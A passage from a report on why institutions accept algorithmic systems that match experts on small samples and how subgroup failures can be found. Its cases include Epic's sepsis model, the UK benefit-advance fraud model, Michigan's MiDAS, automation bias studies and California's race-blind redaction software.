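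Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare precision, they set each system's alert threshold so the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
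| Share of patients flagged who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every health system, but most of its warnings were still false. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each system, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations used version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1.

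The subgroups that mattered most here were hospitals. Testing version 1 at hospitals other than those where Epic had tested it revealed how it performed there, which a larger sample from Epic's test hospitals would not have done.

### The UK model for benefit advances

Welfare agencies have published much less about their tests. In the UK, people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance and repay it later. The National Audit Office reported in 2020 that about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for advances had cost between £98 million and £147 million over about 18 months. In 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced a machine-learning model that assesses each request before payment and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses them.

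Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, attributes the model's adoption to fraud losses and doesn't mention any test against employees' decisions before launch. There may have been one, but without seeing the results, nobody outside the department can judge whether the model was accepted on good evidence.

In July 2025, after years of pressure from campaigners, the department published its own fairness analysis. For each group, it compared how often the model referred claimants with how often employees then refused the advance. The model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, but those referrals were less likely to be correct, which suggests that it overestimated their risk. The department conceded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

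The model was also more likely to refer people who were not UK nationals, but after a referral, employees refused their requests about as often as those of UK nationals. The extra referrals could have been justified, or employees could have been too suspicious of the same people, since the analysis treats an employee's refusal as proof that the referral was correct. Having employees assess requests that the model had not referred, without knowing its assessment, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

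The department could fully measure the risk of discrimination for only one characteristic protected by British equality law, age. It said it had limited data on the others. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the design of the data systems prevented tests for bias by race or gender, and that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

The department defends the model by saying that "Real people always make the final call". This is a real safeguard, because the model can't refuse anyone by itself. The case also differs from the invented benefits office, where no caseworker looks at the decision. But a review may delay money that the claimant needs for bills, and an employee who knows that the model refers only the riskiest requests may be suspicious from the start. The direct savings are also fairly small. Over three years, employees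 refused about 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk, which saved less than £5 million.

Campaigners had more difficulty showing harm from an algorithm used by the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for benefit fraud investigations. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People investigated it because they suspected it unfairly targeted disabled people. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that after three years they had "not been able to prove the algorithm makes any decisions" about claims. The algorithm gives each claimant a risk score, but caseworkers review every case, receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases, and don't see the scores. Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was not causing unfair investigations of disabled people.

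Foxglove doesn't identify this algorithm as the one for benefit advances, so its finding doesn't show whether that model influences employees. But if caseworkers do work this way, the department can test the scores unusually well by comparing them with human decisions on low-risk as well as high-risk cases.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced an old computer system with the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which made decisions without people. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency charged over 40,000 people with fraud and demanded up to four times the benefits they had received, plus interest.

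Officials later reviewed more than 22,000 cases and found that about 93% of the accusations were wrong. Gilman attributes the review to the agency, while a federal court opinion that she quotes attributes it to the state's Auditor General. Legal-aid lawyers had noticed the problem much earlier, because hundreds of people called them about accusations they didn't understand. Judges who heard appeals had also criticised the agency's evidence.

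Some of MiDAS's errors arose because it spread a person's earnings evenly over each quarter. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job, the system would assign about $460 to each of the 13 weeks. It would then treat her truthful report of no income in the tenth week as false. The system also used incomplete data, because the agency had not transferred its old records accurately.

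The system then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these people no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to look at their accounts, and the agency didn't write, email or phone to tell them. If they didn't answer, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud. It did not check whether a discrepancy was deliberate or an honest mistake.

Gilman does not mention the agency testing the system against its investigators before launch. Even a tiny test would probably have exposed the problem. If 93% of accusations were wrong, an investigator who checked three at random would have found at least one false accusation more than 99.9% of the time. The reviewed cases may not have been typical of all 40,000, but such a check would have been useful even at a much lower error rate. MiDAS is therefore a poor example of the danger of small samples. In 2017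 the state passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud decisions.

### Which cases fit the pattern

This section concerns a pattern in which a system gains acceptance because it matched experts on a limited sample, an institution relies on it, and it fails a subgroup in a way that the overall result concealed.

| System | Did its case rest on matching experts? | Did an institution rely on it? | Did it fail a subgroup? |
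|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-cleared imaging software | Often, at least in part | Yes | Usually unknown |
| Chest X-ray model that missed untreated collapsed lungs | Yes, in research papers | Not shown | Yes |
| CheXzero | Yes, in research papers | Not shown | Yes, though the size of the gap is uncertain |
| Chest X-ray models of 2021 | No, labels came from written reports | No | Yes, for disputed reasons |
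| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | No | Yes | Yes, at some hospitals |
| UK model for benefit advances | No such test is public | Yes, with human review | Probably, for claimants aged 35 and over |
| MiDAS | No | Yes | It failed most of the people it accused |

None of these cases clearly has all three parts. CheXzero and the model that missed untreated collapsed lungs fit best, since a strong overall result concealed a failure in both, but they are research models. Epic's model failed because of its labels and its poor transfer between hospitals. The American health-care program had a similar label problem, since it predicted costs when hospitals wanted to know about illness. MiDAS failed because of bad rules and data that nobody checked.

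The cleared imaging products are the most likely place to find a complete example, because many hospitals use them and the evidence behind them is often expert labels on a few hundred cases. The published record doesn't show whether they fail subgroups, since 468 of the 545 published validation studies lack the figures needed to tell.

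## Why institutions accept agreement as enough

A hospital that buys an imaging product with no published results for women or older patients can still test it on its own patients. Surveys of American hospitals show roughly how many test their predictive software, though the questions cover predictive models in general, such as those that estimate sepsis risk, and not only imaging software.

### What hospitals check

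Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey about predictive models connected to electronic health records. The University of Minnesota's summary of their *Health Affairs* study, *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, reports that about 65% of the hospitals used such models. It also reports that 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, which are percentages of the hospitals that used models, according to MedTech Dive.

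*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports more testing in the following year's survey.

| What hospitals with predictive AI evaluated | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Performance after introduction | not asked | 58% | 79% |

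Nong's figures seem to match the "all or most" measure, so comparing them with the last column would exaggerate the progress.

Very few hospitals said they had tested nothing. But 15% didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked them for bias, although the association had asked for answers from the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology.

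Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, combined the three kinds of evaluation. In 2024, 47% of hospitals with predictive models carried out all three for most or all of their models, and 33% carried out none of them that widely. (Some of that 33% had tested a few models.)

Use has continued to grow. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. They give no figures on local testing, so the 2024 results appear to be the latest national ones.

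UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), a smaller survey of just over two dozen leaders of American health systems, suggests that "tested" can mean many things. Although 92% said they evaluated AI from outside suppliers before use, their methods ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots and informal approaches, and only 44% had a dedicated testing environment. The sample is tiny, and UPMC promotes its own testing platform. But the national surveys also leave the extent of testing unclear, since a hospital that looked at 50 predictions and one that looked at 50,000 could both truthfully report that they had evaluated accuracy.

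None of these surveys included a question about why a hospital had accepted its model, so they can't show how many institutions rely on a model because it matched experts. They also cover only American hospitals. For schools and welfare offices, the evidence in this report comes from individual cases such as Texas and the UK's benefit advances.

### The cost of labels

The simplest explanation for weak testing is that expert labels are expensive. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes a Stanford audit of a model that identifies patients for advance care planning, which means discussing the care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The auditors compared the model with clinicians' judgements. They started with 409 usable labels, but had 225 cases after matching the labels to the model's predictions and to patients' demographic records.

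When the model flagged a patient, the clinicians agreed 80% of the time overall, but only 29% of the time for Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was recorded as "Other". For many other groups, the auditors had fewer than ten patients and could not draw a conclusion. Even with Stanford's resources, they ended up with only 225 cases, and a small rural hospital will probably have fewer.

Money and skills seem to matter, as Nong's team found more testing in hospitals with more of both. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons the team suggested for skipping evaluation, including cost, a lack of skills, no financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it, but the survey didn't measure hospitals' reasons. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review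 of research on hospital AI, describes shortages of time, money and training, but notes that the studies don't establish whether these shortages cause the other problems.

Cost can't be the whole explanation. Hospitals can check many of their models without paying a panel of experts, because the models predict events, such as readmission, that later show up in the hospital's records. In 2024 at least 14% of hospitals evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy but not for bias. These hospitals already had something to compare the predictions with, so breaking the results down by age and sex would have cost little, even if the smallest groups still needed more cases.

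### Suppliers and rules

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their electronic records, according to Chang and colleagues. The supplier knows what data it used to train the model and where it tested the model. The hospital may get only a summary and the option to turn the model on.

Everson and colleagues found that hospitals using Epic's records system were 22 percentage points more likely than those using Oracle's to have adopted, or to plan to adopt within a year, generative AI that produces text such as draft notes, after allowing for other differences. They conclude that adoption may depend more on a hospital's records supplier and its money to buy the tools than on its ability to evaluate them. They also mention imitation of other hospitals as a likely cause, but did not measure it.

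In the survey, among hospitals that already used generative AI or would soon, those with all three kinds of evaluation were 12 points less likely to be current users than those with only one kind. Careful hospitals might be waiting, but that wouldn't explain why hospitals with no such evaluation were also less likely to be current users than those with one. The survey covers a single moment, so it can't show whether testing delays adoption or whether some third factor affects both.

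Dependence on a supplier makes it harder to know what to test, but testing is usually still possible. Outside researchers tested Epic's sepsis model, and the invented benefits office could run its supplier's model on as many old claims as it liked.

Rules may explain why buyers don't ask for more evidence. If a regulator or purchasing form requires one overall figure, a supplier has little reason to volunteer twelve more, especially since one of them may look bad by chance. The scarcity of subgroup results in the FDA's public summaries fits this explanation, but the summaries don't show what buyers asked for in private. Rules can also require more disclosure. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a federal rule that required developers of certified health software to give users information for evaluating AI tools, though this helps only hospitals with someone who can use the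 information.

### Savings arrive before complaints

An institution can usually count its savings more easily than its errors. Texas, for example, estimated its savings from machine scoring. If a caseworker in the benefits office needs 20 minutes per claim and the office handles 100,000 claims a year, the model saves about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time jobs, and the saving appears in the first year's budget.

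Suppose the model wrongly refuses 1,000 seasonal workers a year. If one in ten appeals, the office receives about two such appeals a week. Different officials may handle them, and each successful appeal corrects one decision without anyone connecting it to the others. The 900 people who don't appeal leave no sign of a mistake in the office's records. So the managers could sincerely say that the model saves money and causes few complaints.

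This explanation can hold even when everyone is careful and honest, but it depends on how easily people can appeal and whether anyone looks for patterns in the appeals. In Michigan, legal-aid lawyers saw the pattern long before the unemployment agency corrected it.

### Checks that protect the institution

Sociologists offer a less charitable explanation. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt procedures outsiders consider proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, even if the procedures do little for the work. An organisation may then keep the procedure separate from its daily work and avoid looking too closely at the results. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) argues that auditors often check that an organisation has a system of controls without examining the quality of what it produces, and that an audit can reassure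 the public while giving it little information.

A validation report can help protect an institution whether or not anyone learned anything from it. If a claimant sues, a benefits office can show that it tested the model on 3,000 cases and got 95% agreement. A breakdown by group that revealed a failure might weaken this protection, since it would prove that the office knew about the failure.

If this explanation is right, we would expect institutions to run tests but seldom change their plans because of the results. The evidence is mixed. The Texas Education Agency's report on its scoring engine called the scoring fair in its opening summary, even though it contained subgroup results that exceeded its own limit. That looks a little like ceremony, although the agency did publish the figures. But the radiology managers whom Lebovitz and colleagues followed came to doubt even the labels, so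 they were trying to find out whether the tools worked.

If cost is the main obstacle, paying for labels should produce better tests. But if institutions test mainly to protect themselves, requiring tests will produce more reports that nobody uses.

### Expecting a small sample to resemble the whole

Managers may also overestimate the strength of the evidence. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked people at professional meetings of psychologists to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that a separate test of 10 more people would also give one. The typical answer was 85%. Tversky and Kahneman put the reasonable answer at about 48%, and only 9 of their 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

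In "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers", Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect even a small random sample to be very similar to its population. A manager who thinks this way will see six claims from a rare group as a fair picture of that group. He may also expect 95% agreement overall to mean about 95% agreement for every group in the sample. Or he may assume that a model that is good at one task will be good at related ones, as a colleague would be.

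The respondents were trained researchers answering a question about replication, so the study is only indirect evidence about managers who buy software. But it suggests that statistical training isn't a complete defence. It also reduces the need to explain managers' behaviour by self-protection, because a manager who honestly believes that 3,000 cases cover everyone has no reason to ask for a breakdown.

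### Why a human reviewer may miss the errors

An institution with weak evidence often promises that a person will review the model's output. The review helps only if the person notices when the output is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a category on a standard scale for breast findings. For each one, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong on purpose.

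| Radiologists' experience | Correct answers when the suggestion was correct | Correct answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias on a large scale, and experience reduced but did not remove it. The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without any. Reading a series of images in an experiment also differs from working in a clinic, where a doctor can order another scan.

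Even if the benefits office hired someone to review every refusal, and that reviewer resisted wrong advice as well as the most experienced radiologists did, only about 455 of the 1,000 seasonal workers whom the model wrongly refuses would get their money. The less experienced reviewers that a busy office is likely to hire might correct only 200 of these refusals.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, as experiments like the one on mammograms suggest. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of its model by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the blame may fall on that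 employee rather than on the people who chose the model.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm beforehand and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. This seems right where the reviewer is the main safeguard, but it may be too strict where there are several. Agencies could also find it hard to produce such evidence without first trying the system on a small scale.

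### When people distrust the tool

People sometimes rely too much on algorithms, but they also reject algorithms that would help them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They seemed to lose confidence more quickly after the model's mistakes than after a person's.

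Managers and caseworkers can disagree about the same system, perhaps partly because they see different evidence. Managers see a 95% agreement rate, while caseworkers see the individual claims the model gets wrong, some of them absurdly. As a result, managers could trust the model too much and caseworkers too little.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) observed distrust of this kind in real decisions. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers met to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county randomly chose some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20, much like the one in Allegheny County. The researchers analysed recordings of 41 meetings covering 207 reports.

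The caseworkers discussed each report before looking at the score. They found scores in the middle of the scale useless for a yes-or-no decision. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained the difference away by arguing that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history, or that it lacked information about a recent divorce or a parent already in treatment. A high score changed the decision in only two cases.

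Some of these objections were sound, because the tool used historical records and had no information from the current report. Others rested on guesses about how it worked. For example, the caseworkers talked as if parents' criminal records raised the score, but the tool didn't use them.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. The margin of error for a score ten points higher runs from about 60% lower odds of an investigation to about 80% higher odds. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced. The transcripts are better evidence that the scores had little influence, because they show few changed decisions.

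These caseworkers had already reached a view as a group when they saw the tool's suggestion, while the radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. This difference may partly explain why the caseworkers resisted the tool and the radiologists didn't. If so, an institution could reduce automation bias by having reviewers decide before seeing the suggestion, though it would then save much less of their time.

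Despite their independence, the caseworkers weren't good at checking the tool, because they never questioned a score that matched their own view. One said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." They treated agreement as confirmation, much as an institution does when it accepts a model for matching experts. If the tool and the caseworkers both underestimated the danger to the same kind of child, nobody at the meeting would have had a reason to look again.

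To make up for weak validation, a reviewer therefore has to disagree mainly where the model is wrong, which requires information that the model lacks and time to use it. Disagreeing often is not enough. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer reverses a quarter of its decisions at random. She will correct about 12 mistakes and turn about 238 correct decisions into wrong ones.

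### When acceptance is reasonable

An institution that waits for perfect evidence keeps its existing system, which may be poor. Even trained scorers in Texas often disagreed about the same answer. Caseworkers get tired, differ in how strictly they read the rules, and fall behind while people wait for money. Someone who objects to a model's mistakes should compare them with these problems.

Suppose independent judges examine a large sample of claims at the benefits office and find that caseworkers decide 8% of claims wrongly, whoever the claimant is. The model wrongly decides 40% of claims from the 2,000 people a year in temporary accommodation, and 4% of claims from everyone else.

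| Who decides | Wrong decisions, temporary accommodation | Wrong decisions, all others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide every claim | 160 | 7,840 | 8,000 |
| Model decides every claim | 800 | 3,920 | 4,720 |
| Caseworkers decide for temporary accommodation, model for the rest | 160 | 3,920 | 4,080 |

If the office didn't know about the weak group and spent six months on further tests, caseworkers would make about 1,640 more mistakes in that time than the model would have. This is a good reason to start early, but it is less convincing to people in temporary accommodation, who would face about 320 extra mistakes if the model were used during those six months. The last row shows that once the office knows where the model fails, it doesn't have to help one group at the other's expense. Even before then, it could start with the kinds of claim it has tested best.

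The argument also requires measuring how often the caseworkers are wrong, which their agreement with the model doesn't show. An office that says its caseworkers are too unreliable to keep can't also treat their decisions as proof that the model is right. It needs evidence from another source, such as the judges in this example. Many defences of automation omit this point.

Over-trust means relying on a model more than the evidence justifies, so whether an institution's reliance is reasonable depends on how much it delegates to the model as well as how good the model is. A hospital can accept weaker evidence for a model that decides which scans a radiologist reads first than for one that decides which patients to send home, because the radiologist will still read every scan. It also matters how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it, since a late payment is easier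 to put right than an eviction.

It also helps to ask what the institution would have done with a worse result. The benefits office's test could have changed its plans if the office had decided in advance to reject the model below 90% agreement, and to keep caseworkers for any group with fewer than 60 claims in the sample. But if it had dismissed the caseworkers before the results came in, it was going to rely on the model regardless.

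## Validation practices that reveal subgroup failures

Even if a benefits office decides in advance which results would make it reject a model, it still needs tests that can produce those results. Measuring a single agreement rate on old claims will seldom produce them. Other practices can find failures in small groups, but each misses some kinds, so an institution will usually need several.

### Groups named in advance

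Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's performance separately for each subgroup. An office that uses a model to decide claims lists the subgroups, samples enough claims from each, and reports each subgroup's rate of agreement with the experts, along with its margin of error. The office has to list the subgroups before seeing the results, because someone who knows the results can merge a badly treated subgroup with a better-treated one, or pick out a subgroup that did badly by chance.

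The office should also say how large a gap it will tolerate. With enough claims, even a gap of half a point becomes statistically significant, though few claimants would notice it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore includes tests of whether a group's gap exceeds a chosen tolerance.

Ordinary margins of error apply to one group at a time, so when there are many groups, some of the margins will be wrong by chance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once. They use the bootstrap, which redraws cases from the sample many times to see how much the results vary. The same analysis can flag some groups and certify that the model does well enough on others.

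This practice would have exposed the failure among claimants in temporary accommodation, but not the X-ray model's reliance on chest drains, because nobody had recorded the drains. It also assumes that the reference labels are correct. Where labels already exist, the analysis takes an afternoon. Most of the expense comes from labelling extra cases in small groups.

### Groups that nobody named

In slice discovery, a program searches for groups of cases, called slices, on which a model makes unusually many mistakes. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires that a slice's error rate exceed the overall rate by a set margin and that its members be similar enough for a person to interpret the slice. The search needs labelled cases from outside the training data, because a deep learning model may make almost no mistakes on those it was trained on.

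Many of these programs cluster images that a computer measures as similar and on which the model makes similar errors. A person then looks at a cluster and tries to say what its images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do this correctly. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and used two slice discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group its mistakes. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of photographs, some of which were just random mistakes, and described where they thought the model did badly.

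The researchers then collected more photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
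| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes. A group that looked coherent was no more likely to be real. Students' descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two programs' groups overall. All three students who saw the same group agreed on what it showed in only a quarter of cases.

Such a group can mislead because the program picks out mistakes. Suppose it gathers 20 photographs of giraffes behind fences, and the model has missed the giraffe in every one. The fences may not be the cause, because the program may have left out 200 photographs of fenced giraffes that the model got right. Johnson and colleagues therefore urge users to check their hypotheses as well. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) similarly argues for keeping the search separate from the test, and *Fisher-Glass Learning*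 (2026) fixes the rule for who belongs to a group before testing it on untouched data. If a search of the archive suggests that the benefits model fails on handwritten claims, the office should draw new handwritten claims and check whether the model fails on those too.

If a search for failing subgroups finds none, that is only weak evidence that none exist. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate these search programs and no list of true failures to compare their results with. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), users often choose the number of groups by rule of thumb, although this number strongly affects the quality of the groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated group among all combinations of attributes is as hard as a general learning problem. According to *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024), experts believe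 no efficient method can solve that problem except for very simple kinds of group.

Confirming that a model fails on a group the search turns up requires new labels, which cost much more than the computing. *Beyond Metadata* warns that these groups may mean little to a doctor, and a hospital can't do much if it knows only that its model fails on "cluster 14".

### Changing one feature of a case

A paired test runs the model on two versions of a case that differ in one respect, like the patient profiles with different names that Kusner and Loftus describe. The benefits office could take 200 claims from people with steady wages and replace the wages with irregular payments that add up to the same yearly total. If only the total matters under the regulations, the model should give both versions the same answer.

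Suppose the answer changes in 12 of the 200 pairs, and in 11 of those the irregular version is the one denied support. If irregular payments had no systematic effect, changes would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.6% of the time. The office can run this test without knowing which claims deserved support, so it needs no expert labels beyond a quick check that each edited claim still makes sense.

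Paired tests also work for groups that hardly appear in the archive, because the office can edit ordinary claims to look as if they came from fishing crews. They work on secret models too, provided the supplier lets the office run as many claims as it likes.

The main weakness of tests that edit one feature of a case and compare the decisions is that someone has to think of the feature first, such as the snow behind the wolves in an image classifier's training photos. Edits can also create impossible cases, such as irregular wages beside a bank statement that shows steady ones. A model that wrongly refuses both versions of a claim still passes, because the test only checks whether the two decisions match.

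### Fresh labels from experts

If the reference labels come from old files, new experts can re-judge some of the cases. Boman (2023), in *Human-Curated Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Health Data*, describes a pilot study of a model that outlined tumours in the adrenal glands on CT scans. Its outlines matched the radiologists' closely on most scans, but on some they didn't overlap at all. A radiologist who had not drawn the original outlines examined these failures. The main cause was a bug in the radiologists' drawing software, which confused the left and right glands. On some scans, the model's outline was better than the reference label.

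That review found errors in the labels, but it covered only the worst disagreements. Reviewing only disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the model and the experts share, so the office also has to review claims on which the model and the caseworkers agreed.

The new experts should not see the model's answer, since the mammogram experiment showed that a suggestion can strongly sway even experienced radiologists. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give the same advice in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* for anyone checking programs that search records of what AI systems have done. They also recommend shuffling the cases and using several raters where the judgement is subjective. At the benefits office, the reviewers should not see the first caseworker's decision either.

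Fresh labels are the most expensive item before launch, and they help only if the new experts are free of the old experts' mistakes.

### Race-blind charging in California

A validation in California used several of these practices on software public officials already rely on. A 2022 state law requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision without seeing information about race. Their office must remove explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, people's names, and descriptions of skin colour from a police report's narrative before prosecutors read it.

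In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, an open-source program they built for race-blind case reviews. It uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to find the narrative in a police report and black out the relevant words. It also removes locations, hairstyles and eye colour, which the law doesn't require. Twenty-nine of California's 58 counties reported using bc2, and it supported race-blind reviews of at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

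The researchers filed 819 public-records requests and received 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. For the main test, they left out narratives shorter than 250 words, which often contain nothing to remove, and reports in which an agency had already hidden names. That left 1,067 reports from 88 jurisdictions. They counted a narrative as a failure if it contained a single missed word.

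Reading every narrative by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had a newer model, GPT-5.5, look for missed words. Because two language models may make the same mistakes, a person also labelled 103 reports, and the researchers used those labels to correct the estimates. However, only 25 of the 103 had at least 250 words, so the correction for reports like those in the main test is based on very few cases.

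| Narratives with at least one mention | Before redaction | First version of bc2 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 97.8% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| Explicit race or ethnicity | 25.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Physical description | 23.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Location | 97.8% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Any of the four | 99.7% | 30.0% | 6.7% |

The revised version left a name, a mention of race or a physical description in 3.3% of the 1,067 narratives. Most of these failures were names. Only about two narratives (0.2%) still mentioned race explicitly.

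Overall accuracy would not explain how the first version had failed. It didn't consistently recognise police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, and it left in foreign-language text that could reveal someone's ethnicity. A table by age or sex would not show these subgroup failures, because they depend on how an officer writes and what language a witness speaks. The researchers rewrote the program's instructions to fix them, and the failure rate fell from 30.0% to 6.7%. This measure includes locations, so it is broader than the legal standard. The researchers also found the errors and measured the improvement on the same reports, so they acknowledge that the 6.7% may be too low. Testing the program on a few hundred reports that hadn't been used to revise it would have given a fairer figure.

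Walia and colleagues then asked whether the law achieves its purpose even when a program follows it perfectly. Using 1,445 reports that recorded the arrested person's race, they measured how well a statistical model could tell white from non-white arrestees within a county. With all the information in the report, the model's AUC was 0.82. Removing the information that the law covers lowered it to 0.70, and removing everything that bc2 targets lowered it to 0.63. A model using only basic facts that a prosecutor knows anyway, such as the county and the alleged offence, scored 0.53. bc2's additional removals therefore eliminated 43% of the signal that the law leaves above that baseline. A test of compliance alone would not have revealed this problem, because the fault is in the law itself.

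Reports from prosecutors give a third view of the program. The researchers put the rate of incomplete redaction in 2025 at 0.698%, but the counts for each office suggest that this is too low. They yield 0.698% only if the total includes 93,091 cases from Los Angeles, which supplied no figures on failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. The rate varied from 3.8% in Contra Costa County to two cases out of more than 10,700 in San Luis Obispo County. Police in the two counties may write differently, or prosecutors in one may report missed words more diligently. Rereading a few hundred redacted reports from each county could distinguish these explanations, which a statewide average can't do.

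### Local tests and silent running

An institution can look for local failures by running a model on its own past cases. The American radiology department that Lebovitz and colleagues studied did this with five tools, and none met expectations. This takes little work when the archive already holds decisions. It can reveal that a model transfers badly, but one hospital or office may have few cases from a rare group, and past cases won't show the effect of a form introduced since.

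In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model processes new cases as they arrive, but staff don't see its answers and work as usual. Evaluators later compare the model's answers with the staff's decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Because the software's output couldn't affect any patient, local managers could approve the work as a service evaluation.

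At the benefits office, a silent run of three months would cover about 25,000 claims, 500 of them from people in temporary accommodation. Caseworkers would decide every claim without the model's influence, so no extra labeling would be needed. After launch, the office loses this evidence because its files record the model's decisions instead.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends checking subgroups during a silent run and testing the system on deliberately difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. But silent runs vary in practice, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare. A supplier who says that a hospital "ran the model silently" could therefore mean for a week or for a year.

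A silent run can't show how people will respond to the model. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* treats this response as the key difference between bench tests and tests in real use. A model may do well in a silent run and still do harm once tired reviewers start accepting its mistakes. During the run, the office also has to pay both its caseworkers and the supplier, while claimants wait as long as before.

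### Random audits after launch

In a random audit, a person regularly decides a random selection of cases without seeing the model's answer. The selection has to include cases on which the model was confident, as the random sample in Texas did. Dubois and colleagues likewise advise reviewing cases that an automated detector did not flag.

Suppose the benefits office audits 2,000 of its 100,000 claims a year. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 670 hours, or 2% of the time the model saves. The audit would include about 200 claims with a letter from the advice charity, or 17 a month. If the charity stopped checking its clients and agreement on those claims fell from 98% to 60%, the auditors would find about seven disagreements a month instead of one every three months. Overall agreement would fall by less than four points, so the office would notice the problem much sooner if it broke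 down the results by type of claim.

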